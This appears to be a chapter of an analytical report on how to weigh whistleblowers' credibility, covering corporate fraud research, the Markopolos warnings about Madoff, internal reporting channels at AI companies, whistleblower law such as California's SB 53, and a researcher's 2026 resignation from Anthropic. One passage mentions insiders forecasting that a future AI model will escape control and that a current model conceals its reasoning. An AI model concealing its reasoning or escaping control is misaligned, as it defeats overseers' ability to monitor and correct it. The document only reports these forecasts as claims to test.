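People were more likely to come forward when they had access to information or a financial incentive. Employees mostly had the access but not the incentive. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the study's finding that they "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception was employees who could bring a qui tam suit under American law, which gives a person with evidence that someone has cheated the government part of the money it recovers.

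According to the draft, qui tam rewards influenced detection of fraud against the government without increasing frivolous suits, even though a reward gives people a motive to invent accusations. This fits the Hamburg experiment, where the share of true reports was highest when only true ones earned protection. A qui tam suit likewise pays only when it succeeds. A listener who learns that an accuser hopes for a reward should therefore ask whether a false accusation could have earned it.

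The study could include only frauds that somebody exposed, so it omits any that employees knew about but did not report, or reported without convincing anyone.

### Thirty whistleblowers

The same gap is wider in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), a study done with AI in mind. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent between 1.5 and 3 hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and give many results as ranges because the sources sometimes lacked the information needed.

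Half of the thirty whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it. At least 83 per cent made their last report outside, so at least ten must have started inside and moved out. A journalist who receives a leak may be the second or third person to hear the warning, and can ask for the earlier complaints and their dates.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent, so an outsider can't assume that every whistleblower suffered for it.

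At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third appeared to have a grudge. Beri and Baker tried to allow for people's habit of describing their own motives kindly, but still had to infer motives from public accounts. The finding about grudges is more useful here, because whistleblowers rarely advertise them. The warnings in these cases succeeded, so someone with a grudge can evidently also have a well-founded complaint.

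Beri and Baker's sample doesn't show that a complaint from someone with a grudge is usually true. They explain that it contains only famous, successful reports. People with grudges may have made a thousand false accusations for each of the ten cases in the sample, and none would appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

Publicity also distorts the figures for external reporting. If only one whistleblower in ten ever went outside internal channels, but cases that reached the press or a regulator were 44 times as likely to end up on a public list, 83 per cent of listed cases would be external. Beri and Baker note that research without this bias also finds whistleblowers moving outwards over time, so the direction is probably right even if the percentage isn't. The retaliation figure could be too high, because sackings are more newsworthy than cases where the whistleblower was thanked, or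 too low, because the list omits everyone whom retaliation frightened into silence.

### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

One of the thirty, Harry Markopolos, left a much fuller record than most. A financial analyst in Boston, he warned the SEC about the investor Bernard Madoff. He wasn't an insider and relied on what he could learn outside Madoff's firm. Madoff had chaired the NASDAQ stock market and sat on SEC advisory committees. According to *The Madoff Case*, an online history, Madoff ran a large, legitimate trading business on two floors of a Manhattan tower and a fraud on the floor below. The fraud was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

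Madoff confessed in December 2008, so nobody disputes that the warning was accurate. The reasoning of the people who received it is also unusually well documented, because the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, collected staff e-mails and took sworn testimony, as he told the Senate (Kotz 2009). His office published the findings in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff’s Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General 2009).

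Markopolos sent the SEC eight pages in May 2000 and heard nothing useful. An official in its Boston office asked him to try again, and in October 2001 he sent the same eight pages with five more, according to his own timeline in Regulatory Compliance Watch. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) reports that he argued there were only three possible explanations for Madoff's steady high returns. Madoff was "incredibly talented and/or lucky", was using some undisclosed process that needed investigation, or was running a Ponzi scheme. In November 2005 Markopolos sent a third version, 21 pages long, to Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief in New York, in which he called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

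Markopolos also offered corroboration. In a December 2005 e-mail, *Update on Bernard Madoff* (Markopolos, 2005), he told Cheung that a journalist who had published a sceptical article about Madoff in 2001 was willing to meet her. He later told Congress that it had taken him four hours to see that the business was a fraud, according to The Washington Times (2009).

The SEC dismissed the first two versions of Markopolos's complaint and opened an investigation only on the third. Cheung's team began by asking the examiners who had recently inspected Madoff's firm. One of them, Peter Lamore, who then joined the investigation, replied that the inspection refuted most of what Markopolos alleged. Another, William Ostrow, remarked that Markopolos didn't know Madoff traded in Europe. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, written in her defence, cites these e-mails as good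 reasons for doubting Markopolos. A Ponzi scheme doesn't need real trades, so an assurance that Madoff's trades existed contradicted Markopolos's central allegation.

By her lawyers' account, the e-mails contain doubts about what Markopolos knew but no mention of why he was complaining. Unlike the examiners, he had not been inside the firm. Proof of his sincerity would not have removed these doubts about his competence.

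There were also reasons to question Markopolos's motives. Beri and Baker identify his case as the only one they studied in which money may have been the sole motive. The SEC (2010) described its reward programme at the time as one for insider trading, so it isn't clear that exposing a Ponzi scheme would have earned him anything. Even if he wanted only money, an official who correctly suspected this and looked no further would have been wrong about Madoff.

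Many of the staff also seem to have found the accusation itself unbelievable. The inspector general wrote that they "almost immediately expressed skepticism and disbelief", as quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *How the SEC Failed*. Kotz told senators that many people "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme", The Washington Times (2009) reported. They apparently thought a Ponzi scheme so unlikely to begin with that even a detailed warning did little to change their minds.

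The investigators did look for a second opinion. They questioned Fairfield Greenwich, Madoff's largest client, which said it audited him regularly and had confirmed that he held its money. They also questioned Madoff, who swore he traded in Europe. They asked the SEC's economists for help, but the economists were slow and contributed little. They decided not to approach the SEC's international office because of its reputation. They found no evidence of fraud, required Madoff to register as an investment adviser, and closed the case.

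Agreement between these sources was weak evidence because they weren't independent of the man under suspicion. Fairfield Greenwich had entrusted its clients' money to Madoff and believed what he told it. The staff used the story about Europe to discount Markopolos, but it was a lie that Madoff repeated under oath and later admitted was perjury. The two engineers in the earlier case also relied on the same faulty source, their dashboard, but here the suspect himself supplied the false information.

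The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which Madoff did not control, keeps central records of share holdings for American brokers. According to the inspector general's report, as quoted in *The Madoff Case*, verifying the trades with a third party such as the DTC would have exposed the fraud in 2006. The SEC could have asked the DTC without first deciding whether Markopolos was greedy or whether he understood Madoff's business. In late 2009 the trustee liquidating the firm put investors' losses at at least $21.2 billion.

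Cheung's lawyers dispute that her team was careless. They describe a serious investigation by a small, overloaded branch that relied on colleagues with more expertise. The SEC's inspector general replied in effect that the team never really investigated a Ponzi scheme and spent most of its effort on whether Madoff should register. Both accounts can be true, since the team could have worked hard on the wrong question. The inspector general also found no evidence that any financial or other improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff.

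An outside check also needs someone who can interpret the answer. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints Inspector General Kotz's account of how an outside institution's reply should have worried SEC staff but didn't. Kotz thought clever generalists were not equipped to investigate Madoff.

Markopolos is famous because he was right, but his case doesn't show that regulators should believe everyone who writes to them at length. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints in its 2024 financial year, and 47 whistleblowers received an award. An award requires a successful penalty, so many of the other tips may have been true, but the staff plainly could not investigate all of them as thoroughly as they should have investigated Madoff.

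Officials could have checked Markopolos's warning more cheaply by writing to the depository. Suppose the letter cost $1,000 in staff time and would reliably expose a fraud about to cost investors another $1 billion. It would then be worth sending if the chance of fraud were above one in a million, so even officials who thought Markopolos was almost certainly wrong had reason to send it.

### How much of this applies to AI

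Records could often settle claims about what an AI company has done, as they could in the Madoff case. But an AI company usually keeps its test results, approvals and monitoring records on its own systems, whereas brokers' holdings are also recorded at the depository. Markopolos could also start from the returns that Madoff reported to investors, and outsiders have no comparable series of numbers for an AI model that a company hasn't released.

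If a company rents its computers, their owner may have usage records that would show whether a training run continued after the company said it had stopped. These records wouldn't show whether the run was dangerous. But if an insider can name a record that someone else holds, a suspicious listener can ask the holder about it instead of relying on her word.

Hotline statistics are a poor guide to warnings about AI. Investigators upheld more than 60 per cent of reports in each of the two categories that look closest, product quality and health and safety. But most employers have written safety rules and long experience of accidents, and an investigator can inspect a blocked fire exit. Investigators at an AI company could reach a finding in much the same way if the company had broken a written commitment. If it has broken nothing, which the Right to Warn letter complains is often the case, they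 have no rule to test the report against.

These records don't measure how often forecasts prove correct. The typical organisation in the NAVEX data closes a case in 28 days, which is too soon to confirm a prediction about the next ten years. The 44 per cent rate is therefore not the chance that an insider's forecast of catastrophe is true, and the lack of a rate for forecasts is not evidence against the people who make them. Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that would pay informants a share of the resulting penalties, but a forecast could lead to a penalty only if it came with evidence that someone had broken a rule.

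Markopolos's complaint was partly an inference, because he had never seen Madoff's trading records. He reasoned from returns that were too good to a fraud that was already under way, which implied something an official could check that week. Insiders who predict that a future model will escape control often reason from present facts too, for example that the current model conceals how it reaches its answers. A listener can ask for evidence of that claim now. If it is false, the forecast loses one of its supports, but even if it is true, the listener still has to judge the step from today's model to the future one.

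## Reporting channels at AI companies and whether staff trust them

Harry Markopolos wrote to a regulator because he could not inspect Madoff's books himself. An engineer at an AI company is much closer to the evidence and can usually report a concern to a manager, a hotline or a compliance team. These channels make it safer to speak if they hide her name or stop her employer from punishing her, but they make her easier to believe only if a recipient can examine what she saw and tell others what they found.

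### What OpenAI does with a report

OpenAI published its internal reporting rules in October 2024, before any of its main rivals, and replaced them in January 2026 with a much longer version. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from reports of what it calls AI Safety Concerns.

OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, legal, compliance or an anonymous service called the Integrity Line. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or company policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. If the complaint was about retaliation or certain other subjects, the company may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

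OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings, but they can also go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it. The company says Compliance will tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over.

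Suppose the engineer finds that monitoring was off for two days. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but it lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. If she reports that somebody switched the monitoring off on purpose, an investigator should gather documents and reach a finding. If she reports only that it was off, Compliance may do no more than ask whether the right people knew. She probably has a log of the gap but no evidence of why it happened. To get the more thorough check, she would have to accuse a colleague of something she can't prove, which can make people suspect her of holding a grudge.

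OpenAI has a reason for treating safety concerns differently, because people can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe, while a gap in monitoring can be checked against records. A review that finds the right managers made an informed decision doesn't show that the decision was correct, although the engineer's colleagues may well take it as a verdict against her.

OpenAI's legal department used to have a larger role in handling reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) criticised the earlier arrangement because the lawyers who received the reports would also have to defend the company against them. Compliance now coordinates the process. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI insiders, welcomed the change but considered it unclear how independent Compliance is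 of the lawyers and executives. OpenAI still names Legal among the teams that handle possible violations.

### Anthropic's channel for broken commitments

In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, covered other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a hotline company. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and complaints about him go to Anthropic's president.

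An officer who runs the safety policy should understand a technical complaint better than an HR department would, and get the relevant logs more easily. But a finding that the company broke the policy would reflect badly on the officer, much as some allegations did on the audit executives in Guthrie's experiment.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies. It gave a later version of Anthropic's policy 10 out of 10 for the expertise and resources of its investigators, 5 for having an impartial person to receive reports, and 0 for deadlines to acknowledge a report or tell the reporter the outcome.

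A channel for reporting broken commitments also covers less when the company weakens its commitments. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating, in version 3.0 of its scaling policy, from earlier promises to pause development. If Anthropic continued a training run that the old rules would have stopped, an engineer who objected might have no breach to report through this channel, even though the rule change would not have made the run any safer.

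### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Most of what outsiders know about the other companies comes from the companies' own answers to questionnaires. In November 2025 Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that Google's code of conduct was public and that several internal policies covered whistleblowing. It said staff could report to an ethics officer, compliance, the lawyers, HR, the board or an outside party. It also said that the team handling reports included AI experts, and that the team would acknowledge a report within 7 days and give a final outcome within 90. If the team missed those deadlines, staff could go to the board or a regulator.

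Google's terms for reporting a safety concern are better than OpenAI's. However, outsiders can't read the internal policies, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports promptly and 2 for giving feedback within three months. The scores may be low because Google's later answers were less definite, or because the institute gave little credit for promises it couldn't verify.

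xAI's answers changed a great deal within a few months. In the summer of 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that HR oversaw reports, that staff could not make them anonymously, and that investigators needed management's approval to begin. By November it was reporting that staff could report anonymously, that compliance or legal staff were in charge, and that investigators could act without approval. It named no technical measures to protect a reporter's identity and no deadlines. Staff could go to a manager, the legal department, HR or a public authority, so of these companies xAI seems to rely most on its lawyers. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

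The Future of Life Institute gave Meta full marks for a hotline run by an outside provider and for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework. It gave Meta no marks for feedback deadlines or for a statement that confidentiality agreements don't prevent safety reports. It also judged that Meta's conduct undermined its policies. Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

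The institute's index and AIWI's comparison of company policies both omit Microsoft, so they cannot be used to rank it against the other companies.

| Company | Published policy | Who receives a safety report | Technical expertise | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance | Compliance consults experts | That the review has ended |
| Anthropic | For breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Rated 10 out of 10 | No deadlines found |
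| Google DeepMind | General code of conduct only | Ethics officer, lawyers, HR, board and others | Own AI experts, by its account | Outcome within 90 days, by its account |
| Meta | General policies only | Outside hotline provider and others | Rated 5 out of 10 | No deadlines found |
| xAI | No | Manager, lawyers or HR | Rated 3 out of 10 | No set deadlines |

Even an AI specialist has to rely on the engineer's description of the monitoring logs if he can't open them himself, and he then has to decide whether to believe her, just as a non-specialist would.

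### How much the ratings reveal

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, such as whether it covers contractors and whether staff can appeal. The averages in July 2026 were 5.7 out of 10 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. The institute gives 0 wherever it finds no information, so a low score may mean a bad policy or a secret one. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Meta 2.2. Meta had not answered the questionnaire that time, so part of its improvement may come from telling the institute more.

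The small differences at the top can depend on a single score. The institute gave OpenAI 0 on whether investigators and anonymous reporters can write to each other, down from 10 in November. Yet OpenAI states in its January policy that the Integrity Line lets it communicate with people who remain anonymous. A score of 10 on that point would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6 and erase most of Anthropic's lead.

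OpenAI also received full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, but it sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. If it scored zero on both points and the other correction were also made, its average would be about 4.8. An engineer reporting a concern about a model would therefore be using a weaker system than the published score suggests.

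All nine companies in the index scored 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work. AIWI made such measurement part of a campaign it began in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. In its open call, *AI Companies*, AIWI asks the companies to publish first their policies and then their results, such as how many reports they resolved and how many reporters later left. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and to have it reviewed, though AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure. Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one company, which he would not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

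Published results would also help people outside the company. NAVEX calculates a substantiation rate for reports to its customers' hotlines, but nobody can currently do the same for safety concerns at an AI company. If OpenAI disclosed that its board committee had acted on half of the concerns it received, a journalist would have some idea of how seriously to take the next one.

### What employees say about the channels

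AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies, including contractors, and reports that a large share of them did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, so its finding can't be used to estimate the share across the industry. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may also be unusually worried about whistleblowing.

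The individual remarks are anecdotes, but they describe a problem that a written policy wouldn't reveal. One insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on how to report. If that is true, the company was identifying possible whistleblowers before they had reported anything.

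AIWI is running a larger survey and has invited staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about barriers to speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have released any results yet.

Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI has to check that respondents work at these companies. It recruits through what it calls verified entry points, asks about trivial details that only staff would know, and removes contradictory answers. It advertises that it collects no metadata, but it also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey in order to catch impostors. The two statements may refer to different data. Still, AIWI can't confirm that someone works at OpenAI without learning something about that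 person, and the most frightened employees won't want it to know anything about them.

The results will also depend on who chooses to answer. Suppose 30 per cent of staff distrust their company's channels. If they are three times as likely as their colleagues to take part, the survey will show 56 per cent distrust. If fear makes them only a third as likely, it will show about 13 per cent. A company could avoid this by surveying all of its staff and publishing the response rate. The Future of Life Institute suggests that good practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries for the nine companies cite no such survey.

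### Whether reporting inside is more dangerous

AIWI warns insiders to get independent legal advice before reporting a serious concern inside the company. In support, it cites a figure that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. But most people who report concerns do so internally first, so they would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally did not affect the risk of retaliation.

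AIWI also reports that 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally. If that were true of all whistleblowers, those who reported internally would face about six times the risk of punishment that the others did (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). If 90 per cent of all whistleblowers had first reported internally, their risk would be only about twice as high. Some of the difference in risk probably comes from secrecy, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

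Staff also have a legal reason to be cautious about internal channels. In Digital Realty, the US Supreme Court held that people who report only inside their company, and not to the SEC, don't qualify for protection against retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and need not pass it on to the government.

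Following this advice can make an insider less credible. If she avoids internal channels to protect her job, she may have no dated complaint to show anyone who suspects her of a grudge. A lawyer can help her document the concern in a legally protected way, which would give her a dated record without alerting her manager.

### What the law protects

California Labor Code section 1102.5 has long barred employers from punishing staff who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law, whether to the authorities or to someone senior at work. Until recently this did little to protect AI staff who raised safety concerns, because few safety failures at an AI company broke any law.

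California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made some safety failures by AI developers illegal. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can now report a developer that fails to disclose a critical safety incident, or a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework or makes materially false statements about it. If the framework requires monitoring during training runs, any employee who finds that monitoring was off can report it as a possible breach of the law.

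When employees report a danger that breaks no rule, SB 53 explicitly protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the statute defines in terms of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who works on the model's speed may therefore lack protection for reporting the same danger that a colleague on the safety team would be protected for reporting.

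This may protect safety researchers rather than people who have spent years making models faster. The second group's warnings would be more persuasive, because a sceptic would find it harder to attribute them to ideology.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these risk staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter and tell employees about their rights every year. AIWI noted that OpenAI had not written these duties into its January policy, though it may carry them out anyway. OpenAI seems to open its anonymous channel to all staff, which the law does not require. The quarterly reports could matter a good deal to a suspected engineer, because her warning would reach people above her manager who can order him to produce the logs.

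In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, opened a secure tool that lets whistleblowers report suspected breaches of the act directly to the office. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* explains that the EU's general protection against retaliation was due to cover reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. For the first eight months, an insider who used the tool could therefore lack that protection, unless her report also touched on a subject the law already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

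EU law can also protect people who go to the press. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists the conditions, for example that the authorities did not act in time or that the public faces imminent danger. OpenAI sets out no such right for its staff in California, but it tells them they may go to any public authority without informing the company first.

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. Transformer wrote in December that the bill was unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. Congress had not enacted it by January 2026, according to AIWI.

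A federal law might also leave out the gravest warnings. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that conventional protections might not cover someone worried about human extinction. He suggested that public health law might cover some catastrophes, but it was less clear whether it would cover newer dangers such as AI persuasion. An engineer whose concern wasn't covered would have to find a broken rule in her evidence, and might report a minor violation instead of the danger that frightened her.

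### Protecting people who turn out to be wrong

Most of these protections cover an employee who reasonably believed her concern, even if she turns out to be wrong. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The definition excludes people who knowingly say something false or misleading, but it places no condition on motive. On paper, at least, an engineer who resents her manager can qualify if she has grounds for her concern, although her motive is what her colleagues are most likely to question.

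Honest people need this latitude. In the earlier example of the training runs, an honest engineer's warnings are right only half the time. If the law protected her only when she was right, and her employer would otherwise dismiss her, she would have a 50 per cent chance of losing her job each time she gave a warning. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about AI, the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) call whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions" that protect employees acting in good faith.

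Critics worry that a lenient standard will encourage weak reports. False accusations rose in the Hamburg experiment when reporting alone guaranteed a player's job. But those players knew their accusations were false, and neither OpenAI's definition nor a standard of reasonable cause would protect them. A sincere report based on weak evidence is a harder case, but it may still be useful, since an inspection can be worthwhile even when danger is unlikely.

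AI companies have mostly objected on different grounds. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later supported SB 53. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI full marks for how their own policies protect staff whose reports turn out to be honest mistakes.

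If a court upheld the engineer's retaliation complaint, it might find that she had reasonable cause for her belief. That finding would help her answer anyone who called her deluded, because it concerns her grounds as well as her honesty. But it would probably come years after the training run had finished, and it wouldn't establish that the run had been dangerous.

### Taking evidence out of the company

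Company rules make it hard for an insider to support her warning with documents. OpenAI treats taking its documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". It also forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An engineer who wants to show someone a log therefore has to know which disclosures the law protects, and she may need a lawyer to find out.

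The exception generally gives more protection to disclosures made to regulators than to those made to journalists. She has a much better claim to protection if she takes the log to California's attorney general than if she sends it to a newspaper. A regulator is therefore more likely than a newspaper to receive evidence it can check, rather than only her word. Going to a regulator first may make her more credible to the public later, but only if the regulator investigates and says what it found.

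She can also test her reasoning without taking any documents. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously ask questions of independent experts they help choose, without revealing confidential information. An expert might tell her that a pattern she finds alarming is normal, which would save her from raising a false alarm. If the expert agrees with her, that helps her answer the charge of poor judgement. But the expert has only her description to work from, so can't confirm that the log contains what she claims.

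## Cases of AI employees who warned

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 probably drew more attention than any earlier public warning from an AI employee. Critics questioned his motives, experience and evidence.

### What Jacob Coxon said

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that he had spent three years doing this at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither company was acting responsibly. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he added, in the post that Marks quoted when he replied. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.)

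Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, quotes much of the rest of the thread. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions, and he thought that stopping a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

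Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios the next day he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

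His charge against Anthropic was therefore a judgement about its decision to race, so an investigator could not check it by looking for a skipped test. His account of his colleagues' beliefs was easier to check, because they could contradict him.

### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Staff had to stay six months before owning any shares, and he said he had left after four.

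The shares Coxon gave up might have been worth a great deal. The day after his announcement, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, wrote that Anthropic was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The sale took place on 18 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an Agence France-Presse interview with Coxon. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), a longer French version, says that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. By his own dates, his first shares would have become his about two weeks before the sale. The value of what he gave up can't be calculated without knowing how many shares Anthropic had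 promised him.

He also told Axios that he had kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could still gain from its success even though he left Anthropic shares behind. The content of his warning is better evidence against a financial motive, because a ban on improving models would probably make OpenAI less valuable.

On 9 November the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether holding OpenAI shares undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed the shares were "blood money" but said that he liked money. He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. When Reich pressed him, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking, then admitted that this was a dodge.

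People ridiculed the exchange online, and within days he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. Because he made this promise in November, after being ridiculed, it is weak evidence of why he spoke in September. He has not said which organisations will receive the money, and he may be unable to sell at a good price until OpenAI lists its shares, which it plans to do in 2027. The gift would weaken the suspicion that he wanted to profit from alarm, but critics who consider him a campaigner would probably see a donation to AI safety groups as more campaigning.

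His first answer was embarrassing, but it suggests he isn't a zealot, since a zealot would probably have given up the shares without being asked. He also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, and that he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research.

### How long he worked at Anthropic

Published accounts of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from under two months to three years. The three-year figure comes from a Fortune headline and is wrong, because the article itself gives three years as his combined time at both companies. Coxon says he was there for four months, and Agence France-Presse wrote "a few months".

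The shortest estimate of Coxon's time at Anthropic comes from the commentator Jordan Schachtel, who claimed in a post reproduced by Townhall to have evidence that it was less than two months. Schachtel dated a photograph of Coxon at a machine-learning conference to 8 July 2026, exactly two months before the resignation. In the same post, Schachtel withdrew an earlier correction, so he had already changed his mind about the dates. The photograph can show where Coxon was that day, and perhaps which company's badge he was wearing, but not when Anthropic put him on its payroll. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing his start date from its personnel records.

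On either account, Coxon left before six months and lost the shares. If Schachtel is right, Coxon would have had to work at least four more months to earn them instead of two, which makes the sacrifice somewhat smaller. The shorter stay would weaken his claims about Anthropic's senior staff more, since he would have had less time to hear what they said in private. It would also mean he had misstated a simple fact about himself. His account of OpenAI, where he spent most of the three years, doesn't depend on how long he worked at Anthropic.

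### Whether other people staged the warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 with a warning of his own, was one of the three advocates who reposted Coxon's announcement within fifteen minutes. The fourteenth person to repost it managed AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation connected to Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had funded Coxon's scholarship. In a post that Townhall reproduced, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center wrote that the announcement looked like the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to win support for Democrats to regulate AI.

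Townhall adds that alarm about AI has become a "genius marketing tactic" for the companies. That is hard to reconcile with Thayer's view that the aim was to regulate AI "into oblivion", which would ruin Anthropic. Someone marketing Anthropic would also be unlikely to propose a ban on improving models a few weeks before the company sold shares. Townhall notes that Moskovitz also invests in Anthropic, but his investment gives him a reason to oppose such a ban.

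On 24 September, the media outlet Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation. It claimed that DEY., a public relations firm whose clients include prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the claim to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources. One, whom it described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known figure in AI safety, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

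If this is true, it is awkward for Coxon, who told the interviewer Bret Baier on 9 September that he had not worked with third parties. He might well have hired the firm the day after his post reached 100 million people overnight, and his answer to Baier could still have been honest. But if the firm arranged interviews for Soares before the post, it must have known the post was coming, and Coxon's answer would be hard to defend unless someone else had told the firm. The broadcasters' emails would show who offered them the interviews and when.

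A false denial would be a reason to believe Coxon less about anything that depends on his word, such as what executives say in private, but it wouldn't show that the firm gave him his opinions.

### Colleagues who agreed with him

Two people who still worked at Anthropic quickly supported what Coxon had said about its staff. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years.

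Hubinger and Marks can each report first-hand what they believe, though they are not independent witnesses to the danger. Axios had also talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly frightened, which supports Coxon's claim about private fears.

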